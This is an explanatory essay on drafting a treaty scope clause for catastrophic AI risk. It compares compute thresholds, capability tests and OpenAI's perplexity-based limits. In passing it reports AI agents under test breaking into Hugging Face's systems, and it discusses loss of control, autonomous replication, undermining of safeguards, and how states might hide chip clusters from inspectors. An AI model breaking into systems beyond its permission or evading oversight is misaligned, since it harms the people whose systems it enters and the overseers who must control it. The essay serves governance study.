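# Defining catastrophic AI risk in a treaty

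## What a treaty definition of catastrophic AI risk has to do

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities or severe disruption to the social and political global order" as examples of that scale. A definition like that is enough for a researcher marking out a subject, but not for a treaty, because officials have to be able to tell whether the treaty's duties apply to a particular data centre, model or experiment.

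A treaty's scope clause sets out what the treaty covers. Writing one for catastrophic AI risk is awkward because the catastrophe has not happened. Drafters can name a proxy (something observable beforehand that stands in for the danger), rely on someone's forecast of harm, or wait for the harm itself.

### How a treaty is built

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and interpreting treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, in one or more documents. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, gives the usual layout: a title, a preamble, the main text, the final clauses, the signatures and, where needed, annexes.

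The preamble gives the reasons for the treaty. The main text normally has a definitions article near the start, which fixes what certain words mean in that treaty, and then sets out what each state must do, must not do, or must let others inspect. Final clauses cover procedure, such as how states join, when the treaty takes effect, and how states can amend or leave it. Annexes hold lists, numbers and methods of measurement. Parties can often change a technical annex by a simpler procedure than the main text requires.

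A word in a treaty has a legal meaning even if the treaty doesn't define it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context (which includes the preamble and annexes) and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A special meaning applies only where the parties intended one. If a treaty used the word "catastrophic" without defining it, each government would have to work out the ordinary meaning for itself, and two governments acting in good faith could reach very different interpretations.

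Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state. Unless the treaty makes signature binding, the state consents to be bound by ratifying it later, which many governments can do only with parliamentary approval. Between signing and ratifying, article 18 obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it, and article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

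The gap between signing and ratifying a treaty can be long. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, legal scholars regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, to enter into force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council, so the convention still had none of the three member-state ratifications it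 needs. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cited by Portfolio, calls the convention "expressive hard law". Its form is binding, but for now it mostly lets governments signal support for AI rules before changing anything at home.

### Who gives up what

Changing a treaty's scope clause can shift the burden of its duties from one group to another, even if the wording of the duties stays the same. One such duty might be to let foreign inspectors examine an AI system before its release. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system broadly, as a "machine-based system" that makes inferences from its input for explicit or implicit objectives (quoted in the journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If the inspection duty used that definition, it would cover the software that reads scans in a hospital and apply to thousands of firms in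 every country that joined. If it covered only the most capable models, it would apply to a handful of companies.

Those companies are spread unevenly across the world. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at a summit in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A narrow scope clause would therefore place nearly all the obligations on a few states. It would also leave out harms that matter a great deal to the others. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the same summit that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country (Berliner Zeitung, *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*). A hacked bank could be a national emergency for Barbados and still come nowhere near several million deaths. *The Evolution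 of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes a sharp divergence between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous, which would come out in an argument about scope.

Scope also determines which actors inside a country the treaty covers. The Council of Europe's convention leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" instead, so AI companies in the two countries would be in different positions under the same treaty.

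A duty can be close to useless if the parties haven't agreed on what it covers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece in The Tribune, points out that it remains unclear which incidents would warrant using it. According to the piece, the Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

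### What there is to regulate

Most proposals attach their duties to some stage in the making of an AI model, so a few technical terms come up constantly.

In training, a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make it perform better. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, uses very large datasets. Post-training is any later training, for example to make the model follow instructions or improve at a particular job such as programming.

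A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer. Developers and regulators count FLOPs to measure how much computation went into training a model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A model can therefore be a frontier model one year and not the next, even if it hasn't changed.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. For example, an evaluation might measure whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw.

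Under article 28 of the Vienna Convention, unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for that state. A rule about training runs would therefore not cover a model whose training ended a month before that date. The definitions article in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example text for a ban on superintelligence, addresses this by counting any further training of an older model as post-training.

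### Deliberate misuse and loss of control

Writers on catastrophic AI risk do not agree on a list of dangers. Chin surveys many lists, of two, three, four or six categories, and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". His own list has six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Two kinds of danger still appear in most of the lists, and these are the two that a treaty on catastrophe would most plausibly cover.

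One kind of risk is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by getting help with a pathogen or chemical weapon, or by attacking the computers that run a power grid. Chin classifies weapons risk as intentional, caused by humans, and arising from the model's competence. The risk depends on marginal uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the AI system than with existing tools such as textbooks and search engines.

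The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot promptly correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

Misuse and loss of control need different treaty wording. Criminal law and arms control have long described a person's act and purpose, and that practice carries over to misuse fairly well. Loss of control may involve no guilty purpose, so drafters have to describe a relation between people and a machine, for which there is much less precedent. The remedies also differ. Chin matches intentional risks with measures such as customer checks and stronger security around models, and unintentional risks with accountability and the analysis of failures.

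Some real cases are hard to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune mentions the incident among the reasons for recent calls for control. The break-in looks like a cyberattack, but it arose from a test. A scope clause limited to people who use AI as a weapon might well not cover it, while one that included every unauthorised intrusion by an AI system would also cover many trivial incidents.

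### Rules that catch too much or too little

Road traffic law has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a proxy for danger. Lawyers call it over-inclusive because it covers cases outside its purpose, such as a driver who does 60 on an empty, dry road and endangers nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases within its purpose, such as a driver who does 45 past a school in fog while reading a text message.

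A ban on "dangerous driving" fits the purpose much better and would deal correctly with both drivers. But somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous, usually after the event, and two judges may disagree, whereas a speed camera can enforce the limit without any judgement. Many countries have both rules, and the vague one works because they also have police and courts whose decisions drivers must accept. Two states in a dispute often have no judge they have both agreed to obey, so vagueness is a bigger problem in a treaty than in a traffic law.

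Three tests follow for any definition of catastrophic AI risk.

The definition should be narrow enough to exclude ordinary AI, which is difficult. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft describe its definition of AI as "possibly too broad" and in need of refinement to leave out spellcheckers and image recognition.

The definition should let one state check whether another is complying. Inspectors or satellites can find a large data centre's buildings, chips and power supply, but an official's intention leaves much less evidence. Evaluations fall in between, because two governments could test the same model by different methods and get different results. Guterres has asked for "comparable assessments and common terminology" between countries, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Without something like these, a capability rule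 would be difficult to check across a border.

The definition should also be stable, so that it still identifies the danger after several years of technical change. Those years begin well before the treaty takes effect, because negotiation and ratification are slow. The Council of Europe's convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Dwan recalls in Goldberg's interview that UN discussions of autonomous weapons go back to 2013. Berliner Zeitung reports that shortly before the November 2026 summit, the negotiators in Geneva merely extended their talks to 2028. The treaty itself can also prompt technical change. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop a different kind of AI that the ban doesn't cover.

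The tests conflict. An exact number makes checking easier but tends to become outdated. General wording lasts longer but gives each government more room to interpret it in its own favour.

### The ways of writing the clause

Chin models the weapons case as a chain with three links: a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of an agent), and a consequence (mass injury and death). Most methods for writing a scope clause apply to some point in such a chain.

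- A compute threshold comes before the hazard, and covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of FLOP.
- A capability threshold covers any model that shows a stated level of ability in evaluations.
- A harm trigger covers systems or incidents that cause, or could foreseeably cause, a stated amount of death, injury or damage.
- A list of prohibited uses names particular acts, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, and forbids them.
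- A general-purpose criterion, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, covers everything of a kind unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit them.

Governments could also decline to define catastrophe at the outset, agree on institutions and general duties, and leave the definition for later.

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force defines catastrophic AI risk. The Council of Europe's convention is not in force, and it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports a proposal made in September, and in November Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework. The evidence on how well each method works therefore has to come from draft treaties, domestic statutes, and older treaties on arms control and the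 environment. All of it transfers imperfectly. States have not bargained over the drafts. Domestic statutes are backed by regulators and courts that can compel a company to hand over its records, a power that one state does not have over another. The older treaties mostly deal with warheads, chemicals and emissions, which, unlike AI models, cannot be copied and sent abroad over the internet.

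## Defining the risk by training compute

A compute threshold turns the scope question into a count of FLOP, and the clause never has to mention catastrophe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows why a drafter might define the risk by training compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does the If Anyone Builds It draft, and the two share much of their wording. The agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot test for that, so in practice the definition depends on the compute limits. The same article treats unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

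### The case for counting operations

The best argument for using compute is that it can be estimated before training starts, when nobody can say with confidence what the finished model will be able to do. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take because they have to book the chips in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's abilities, but they fall back on compute for this reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, which a compute limit also covers.

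Compute also depends on hardware that is hard to make. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares compute to enriched uranium and contrasts it with software, which crosses borders easily. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced processors. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. A treaty body with access to these few companies could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

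A numerical threshold also lets governments avoid arguing over wording. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to agree on what made a warhead dangerous.

A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft from May 2026, counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Specialised tools tend to use far less. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was trained with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's FLOP. Hospital scanners and spellcheckers, which complicated the definition of AI, fall below the threshold, so the treaty needs no words to exclude them.

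As the AlphaFold example also shows, a compute threshold can miss small, specialised models that are dangerous. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny than its general ability would bring. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute clause therefore suits loss of control better than misuse, because the worry about loss of control is mostly about the most general and capable systems.

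### The numbers in the drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four of them set compute thresholds. The table adds an older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). The figures here for *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and others, are the ones Koopmanschap and Barten list.

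| Proposal | Ban above | Monitoring, reporting or licensing above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | No figure listed | No figure listed |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
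| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is shaky. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10^25 as a strict limit, but the earlier paper's discussion of thresholds mentions it as an example from other people's proposals, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a presumption.)

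The thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and most of this thousandfold gap comes from a disagreement about the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from advancing. Since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, they chose a level at which models trained with mid-2025 methods seemed safe, with some margin for better methods. Their limit is deliberately below the frontier, at a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time. Aguirre wants to block superintelligence while letting the existing industry continue. He started from a figure larger than any training run at the time, and would regulate models below it through licensing and strict liability for developers.

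The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a threshold of 10^24, and their draft required states to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that threshold by mid-2025, so the draft would by then have outlawed products in daily use around the world. This may be part of why *A Narrow Path* set its ban a thousand times higher. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by prohibiting only new training.

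### Sixteen chips

The MIRI draft measures computing power in H100s, so faster chips count for more. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The draft requires any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility.

Sixteen H100s running at full capacity perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, they reach 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days, 10^23 in about 73 days and 10^24 in two years. Real clusters don't run at full capacity. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days for 10^22 operations, but they assume that the chips are busy half the time and use 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. If the chips are busy half the time and use 16-bit numbers, every figure doubles.

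The drafters chose the limit of 16 H100s with training times in mind. Someone with an undeclared cluster below that limit could reach the level at which monitoring starts, but would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to own them. A well-funded university laboratory has about that many, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so some academic groups would be at the limit.

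The post-training limit looks weaker. It exists because anyone can download the parameters of many older, powerful models and train them further. A run of 73 days on hardware that nobody has to declare is slow, but a determined group could do it.

Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold, 10^21 operations, would instead cover too much. Training on a single H100 would cross it in about 12 days, or a little over three weeks if two of the chip's 16-bit operations count as one of the 32-bit operations used in their draft. A researcher with one chip would then be subject to their regulations, which could include outside audits and risk assessments.

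### What goes into the total

The drafts count FLOP differently, and the differences can change a total by a factor of a hundred.

Number format is one source of disagreement. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and give no rule for converting the others. The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. If a developer performs 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, the total under the MIRI rule is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is illegal. Read literally, Miotti and Wasil's definition counts none of these operations because they are not 32-bit. Converting them by length gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the same nominal limit.

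Developers also try many training settings and discard most of the resulting models. Aguirre does not count trials that a person has looked at and discarded, while Scher and colleagues include large-scale searches over training settings in their definition of a training run. If a developer trains ten trial models at 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, and a person reviews them and keeps one, the total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP under Aguirre's rule. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, it is 2 × 10^24 FLOP if inspectors treat the whole search as one run.

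The definitions differ most on synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a model on text written by a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. The MIRI definition counts computation that adjusts a model's parameters, and writing text doesn't, so the total is 10^23. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have affected the result, going back until a person has significantly changed the material. It therefore includes the older model's training, and the total exceeds 10^25.

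Aguirre's rule closes an obvious loophole, training small models on the output of large ones, but it is much harder to apply. Someone has to decide what counts as a significant change, and a developer who collects text from the web can't tell how much of it a model wrote. Aguirre doubts that anyone can know what share of new online content AI generates.

### How inspectors would check

Under the MIRI draft, each state would locate its clusters within 120 days, register them with the treaty's technical body, and update the register at least every 90 days. A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing.

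Inspectors would then have to check that the other chips in the building were doing what the operator claimed, which usually means telling training apart from inference, the running of a finished model. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could confine a cluster to inference. That method may not remain reliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which models were trained over connections about a hundred times slower than usual, with comparable results. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

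Counters built into the chips could eventually do much of this. Each chip would log its operations and pass on a signed record, so an auditor could add up the compute used to train a model. Scher and colleagues expect a version that could resist a capable state to take two to five more years to develop.

All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten split verification into keeping watch over declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as thresholds get lower. Comparing their visibility estimates with the running times shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The running times assume 16-bit operations at full speed.

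| H100s in a hidden site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Large cooling plant, mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Difficult to conceal |

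To enforce a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a treaty body would have to find sites of 1,000 chips or fewer, which look like ordinary commercial buildings. To enforce a ban above 10^27 FLOP, it would have to find only the very large sites. MIRI's 10^24 limit leaves a wider margin for error about what a model might do, but a state could more easily break it in secret.

The problem may be smaller or larger than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner who tries hard to hide a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have no traceable owner. If new chips stay under control from the factory onwards, though, the hidden stock can't grow, and it would wear out because AI chips typically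 last only a few years. Hidden capacity would then be most dangerous when the treaty started.

### How long a number lasts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about 2.1 years a developer who stayed within a limit of 10^24 FLOP could match the ability of a model that once took 10^25, and after about 4.2 years one that once took 10^26.

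The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Aguirre cites a figure of 2.5 times a year for image recognition, at which the limit would lose a factor of ten in 2.5 years instead of 2.1. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the same loss would take 3.3 years, and ratifying a treaty can take much of that time.

The MIRI draft leaves a small safety margin. It limits training runs to a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, that limit gives one year of protection, so by August 2026 a permitted run could in principle have matched DeepSeek-V3.

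An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the training compute needed 7.2-fold by itself. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a jump that size would use up most of a tenfold margin with little warning.

The limit on clusters becomes outdated in the same way. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall threefold each year, reaching a single H100 after about two and a half years. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30 per cent a year in the cost of a given level of performance. At that rate, the price of the $500,000 cluster would fall to about $84,000 in five years.

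A compute limit might slow this progress, since researchers also need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past advances would still have been possible under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar view, so their draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence, including training methods that need far less computation. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps 70,000 people attend the main conferences. The draft's precise compute limit therefore depends on a second, much less precise scope clause that applies to people and ideas instead of machines. I think this is the main drawback of a low compute limit.

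### Computation at run time

Training compute excludes the computation a model uses each time it runs. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by having models compute for longer on each question before answering. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ considerably in capability, depending on how much computation their users can pay for.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on training remaining the main source of models' abilities. They respond that a treaty should take effect before any model is dangerous to run, because it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. This depends on their judgement in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer, which may not be true of newer models.

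Aguirre's clause also counts run-time computation. His limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation behind an output, including what is used to generate it. He also limits each AI system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Since he describes a system as connected networks and other software, a group of cooperating copies would probably count as one system.

The speed limit would be harder to check than a training limit. A data centre with 100,000 chips could use about the same amount of power whether it was serving a million unrelated customers or running a single system. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know which chips were working together and on what, which is close to reading the customers' work.

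### What lowering the number costs

Defenders of compute thresholds know that the numbers will become outdated, and all these drafts let someone lower them. Lowering a threshold restores its link to what models can do, at least for a while, but it also makes the rule broader and harder to check.

Suppose the parties lowered the threshold of the MIRI ban tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^23, to make up for two years of progress. A hidden container of 100 H100s could then break the ban in 12 days instead of 117. The university-sized cluster of 16 chips could do it in 73 days, so the parties would have to lower the cluster limit too, and more laboratories would come under inspection. A second cut would lower the training threshold to 10^22, which the same 16 chips could reach in about a week.

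Aguirre accepts that if the 2.5-fold rate held for the most capable systems, a compute limit would not be useful for long, and rules based on risk or capability might have to replace it. He still thinks the years gained would be valuable. This is a reasonable case for a temporary compute threshold, though treaties on dangerous technology usually aim to last longer.

The parties would also need a way to decide how far to lower the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel make this decision whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. The panel would measure performance with a broad set of capability tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger for a treaty because the tests can't reveal unknown dangers, but their proposal relies on them to keep the threshold up to date.

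## Defining the risk by what a model can do

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would test what models can do and use the results to correct a limit on training compute. Drafters could instead set the limit directly on those abilities.

A model that can design a new pathogen is just as dangerous whether its developer used 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train it. A capability threshold would therefore cover a small virology system that a compute threshold misses, and leave out a very large model that can only forecast the weather. It should also need fewer revisions, because the parties wouldn't have to change it if developers learned to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, who thinks a very large part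 of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from this kind of efficiency.

Drafters still have to specify the ability, and inspectors have to be able to show that a model has it.

### Definitions in words

MIRI's definition of superintelligence, used in both the If Anyone Builds It draft and the agreement by Scher and colleagues, is narrow as well as untestable. It covers only an AI that could itself both plan and carry out humanity's destruction, so a program that designs a deadly virus for a person to make and release would not count.

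In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so its wording could well reappear in treaty negotiations.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September the definition required an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders,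 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The early wording would arguably have covered chatbots already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly objects that the bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives this some support, describing existing models as able to hack around restrictions, create new viruses and automate AI research.

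A definition that requires a model to outperform humans in "most domains" is stricter, but someone has to list the domains and choose which humans to compare it with. Suppose officials draw up 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 60 of them and the best specialist at 10. The model would count as superintelligent compared with the average adult but fall far short compared with the best specialists.

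The clause about disempowerment raises a different problem in a treaty. Other countries would be unlikely to accept a definition that protected only the American government, so the text would probably refer to the government of any party. An AI that could overthrow the government of a small island state might be far weaker than one that could overthrow a nuclear power's, and the parties could disagree about whether the ban covered the weaker one. If the definition were in an American statute, American courts could settle that question.

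### Tests for a named danger

Companies have tried to avoid these problems by testing for particular dangerous abilities instead of general ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

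Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies similar thresholds. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Both companies state the threshold in words and use tests as evidence about whether a model has crossed it. Someone at the company makes the final judgement, and another person might judge the same results differently, particularly on weapons, where measuring uplift properly takes trials with human volunteers. That may be acceptable for a company's own rules, but a treaty would need something closer to a score. Its technical annex could list the test tasks, the tools a model may use and the share of tasks a model must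 complete to come under the treaty.

Capability tests are better suited to misuse than to loss of control. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it placed long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet these criteria. These are some of the abilities an AI system would most need to escape human control. A treaty that copied OpenAI's tracked list would have covered hacking and pathogens but left out much of loss of control.

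A list of domains also depends on somebody having thought of the danger in advance, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues preferred compute.

### One score for general ability

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. Using this measure does not require anyone to specify the danger.

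A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text it gives every possible token a probability. To score a model, testers take text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that really came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

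Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A lower score means better prediction, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score.

The table scores two imaginary models on a text of four tokens.

| Correct token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
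|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Log-perplexity (average) | | 0.80 | | 0.68 |

Model B is only slightly better on three tokens and no better on the fourth, but on OpenAI's scale the gap between 0.80 and 0.68 is large. Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures them on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

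| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further new abilities expected |

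The last two rows come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which also reports that Pachocki does not know what the abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Pachocki wants an industry standard with a first limit that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The industry would then agree on further limits. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity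 Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

A treaty limit based on perplexity would reflect gains from better methods, which a compute threshold does not capture. Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If he is right, a limit in FLOP could become worthless in months. Developers can also measure a model's perplexity during training, so they could stop before reaching a limit. Most tests of dangerous abilities give results only after the model exists, and a model can cause harm during the test itself, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

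### Pachocki's caveats

Mint's *Explained* reproduces four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists. The most serious is that perplexity misses improvements made after pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's own figures show little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed OpenAI to make nearly all of its progress between 2023 and late 2025.

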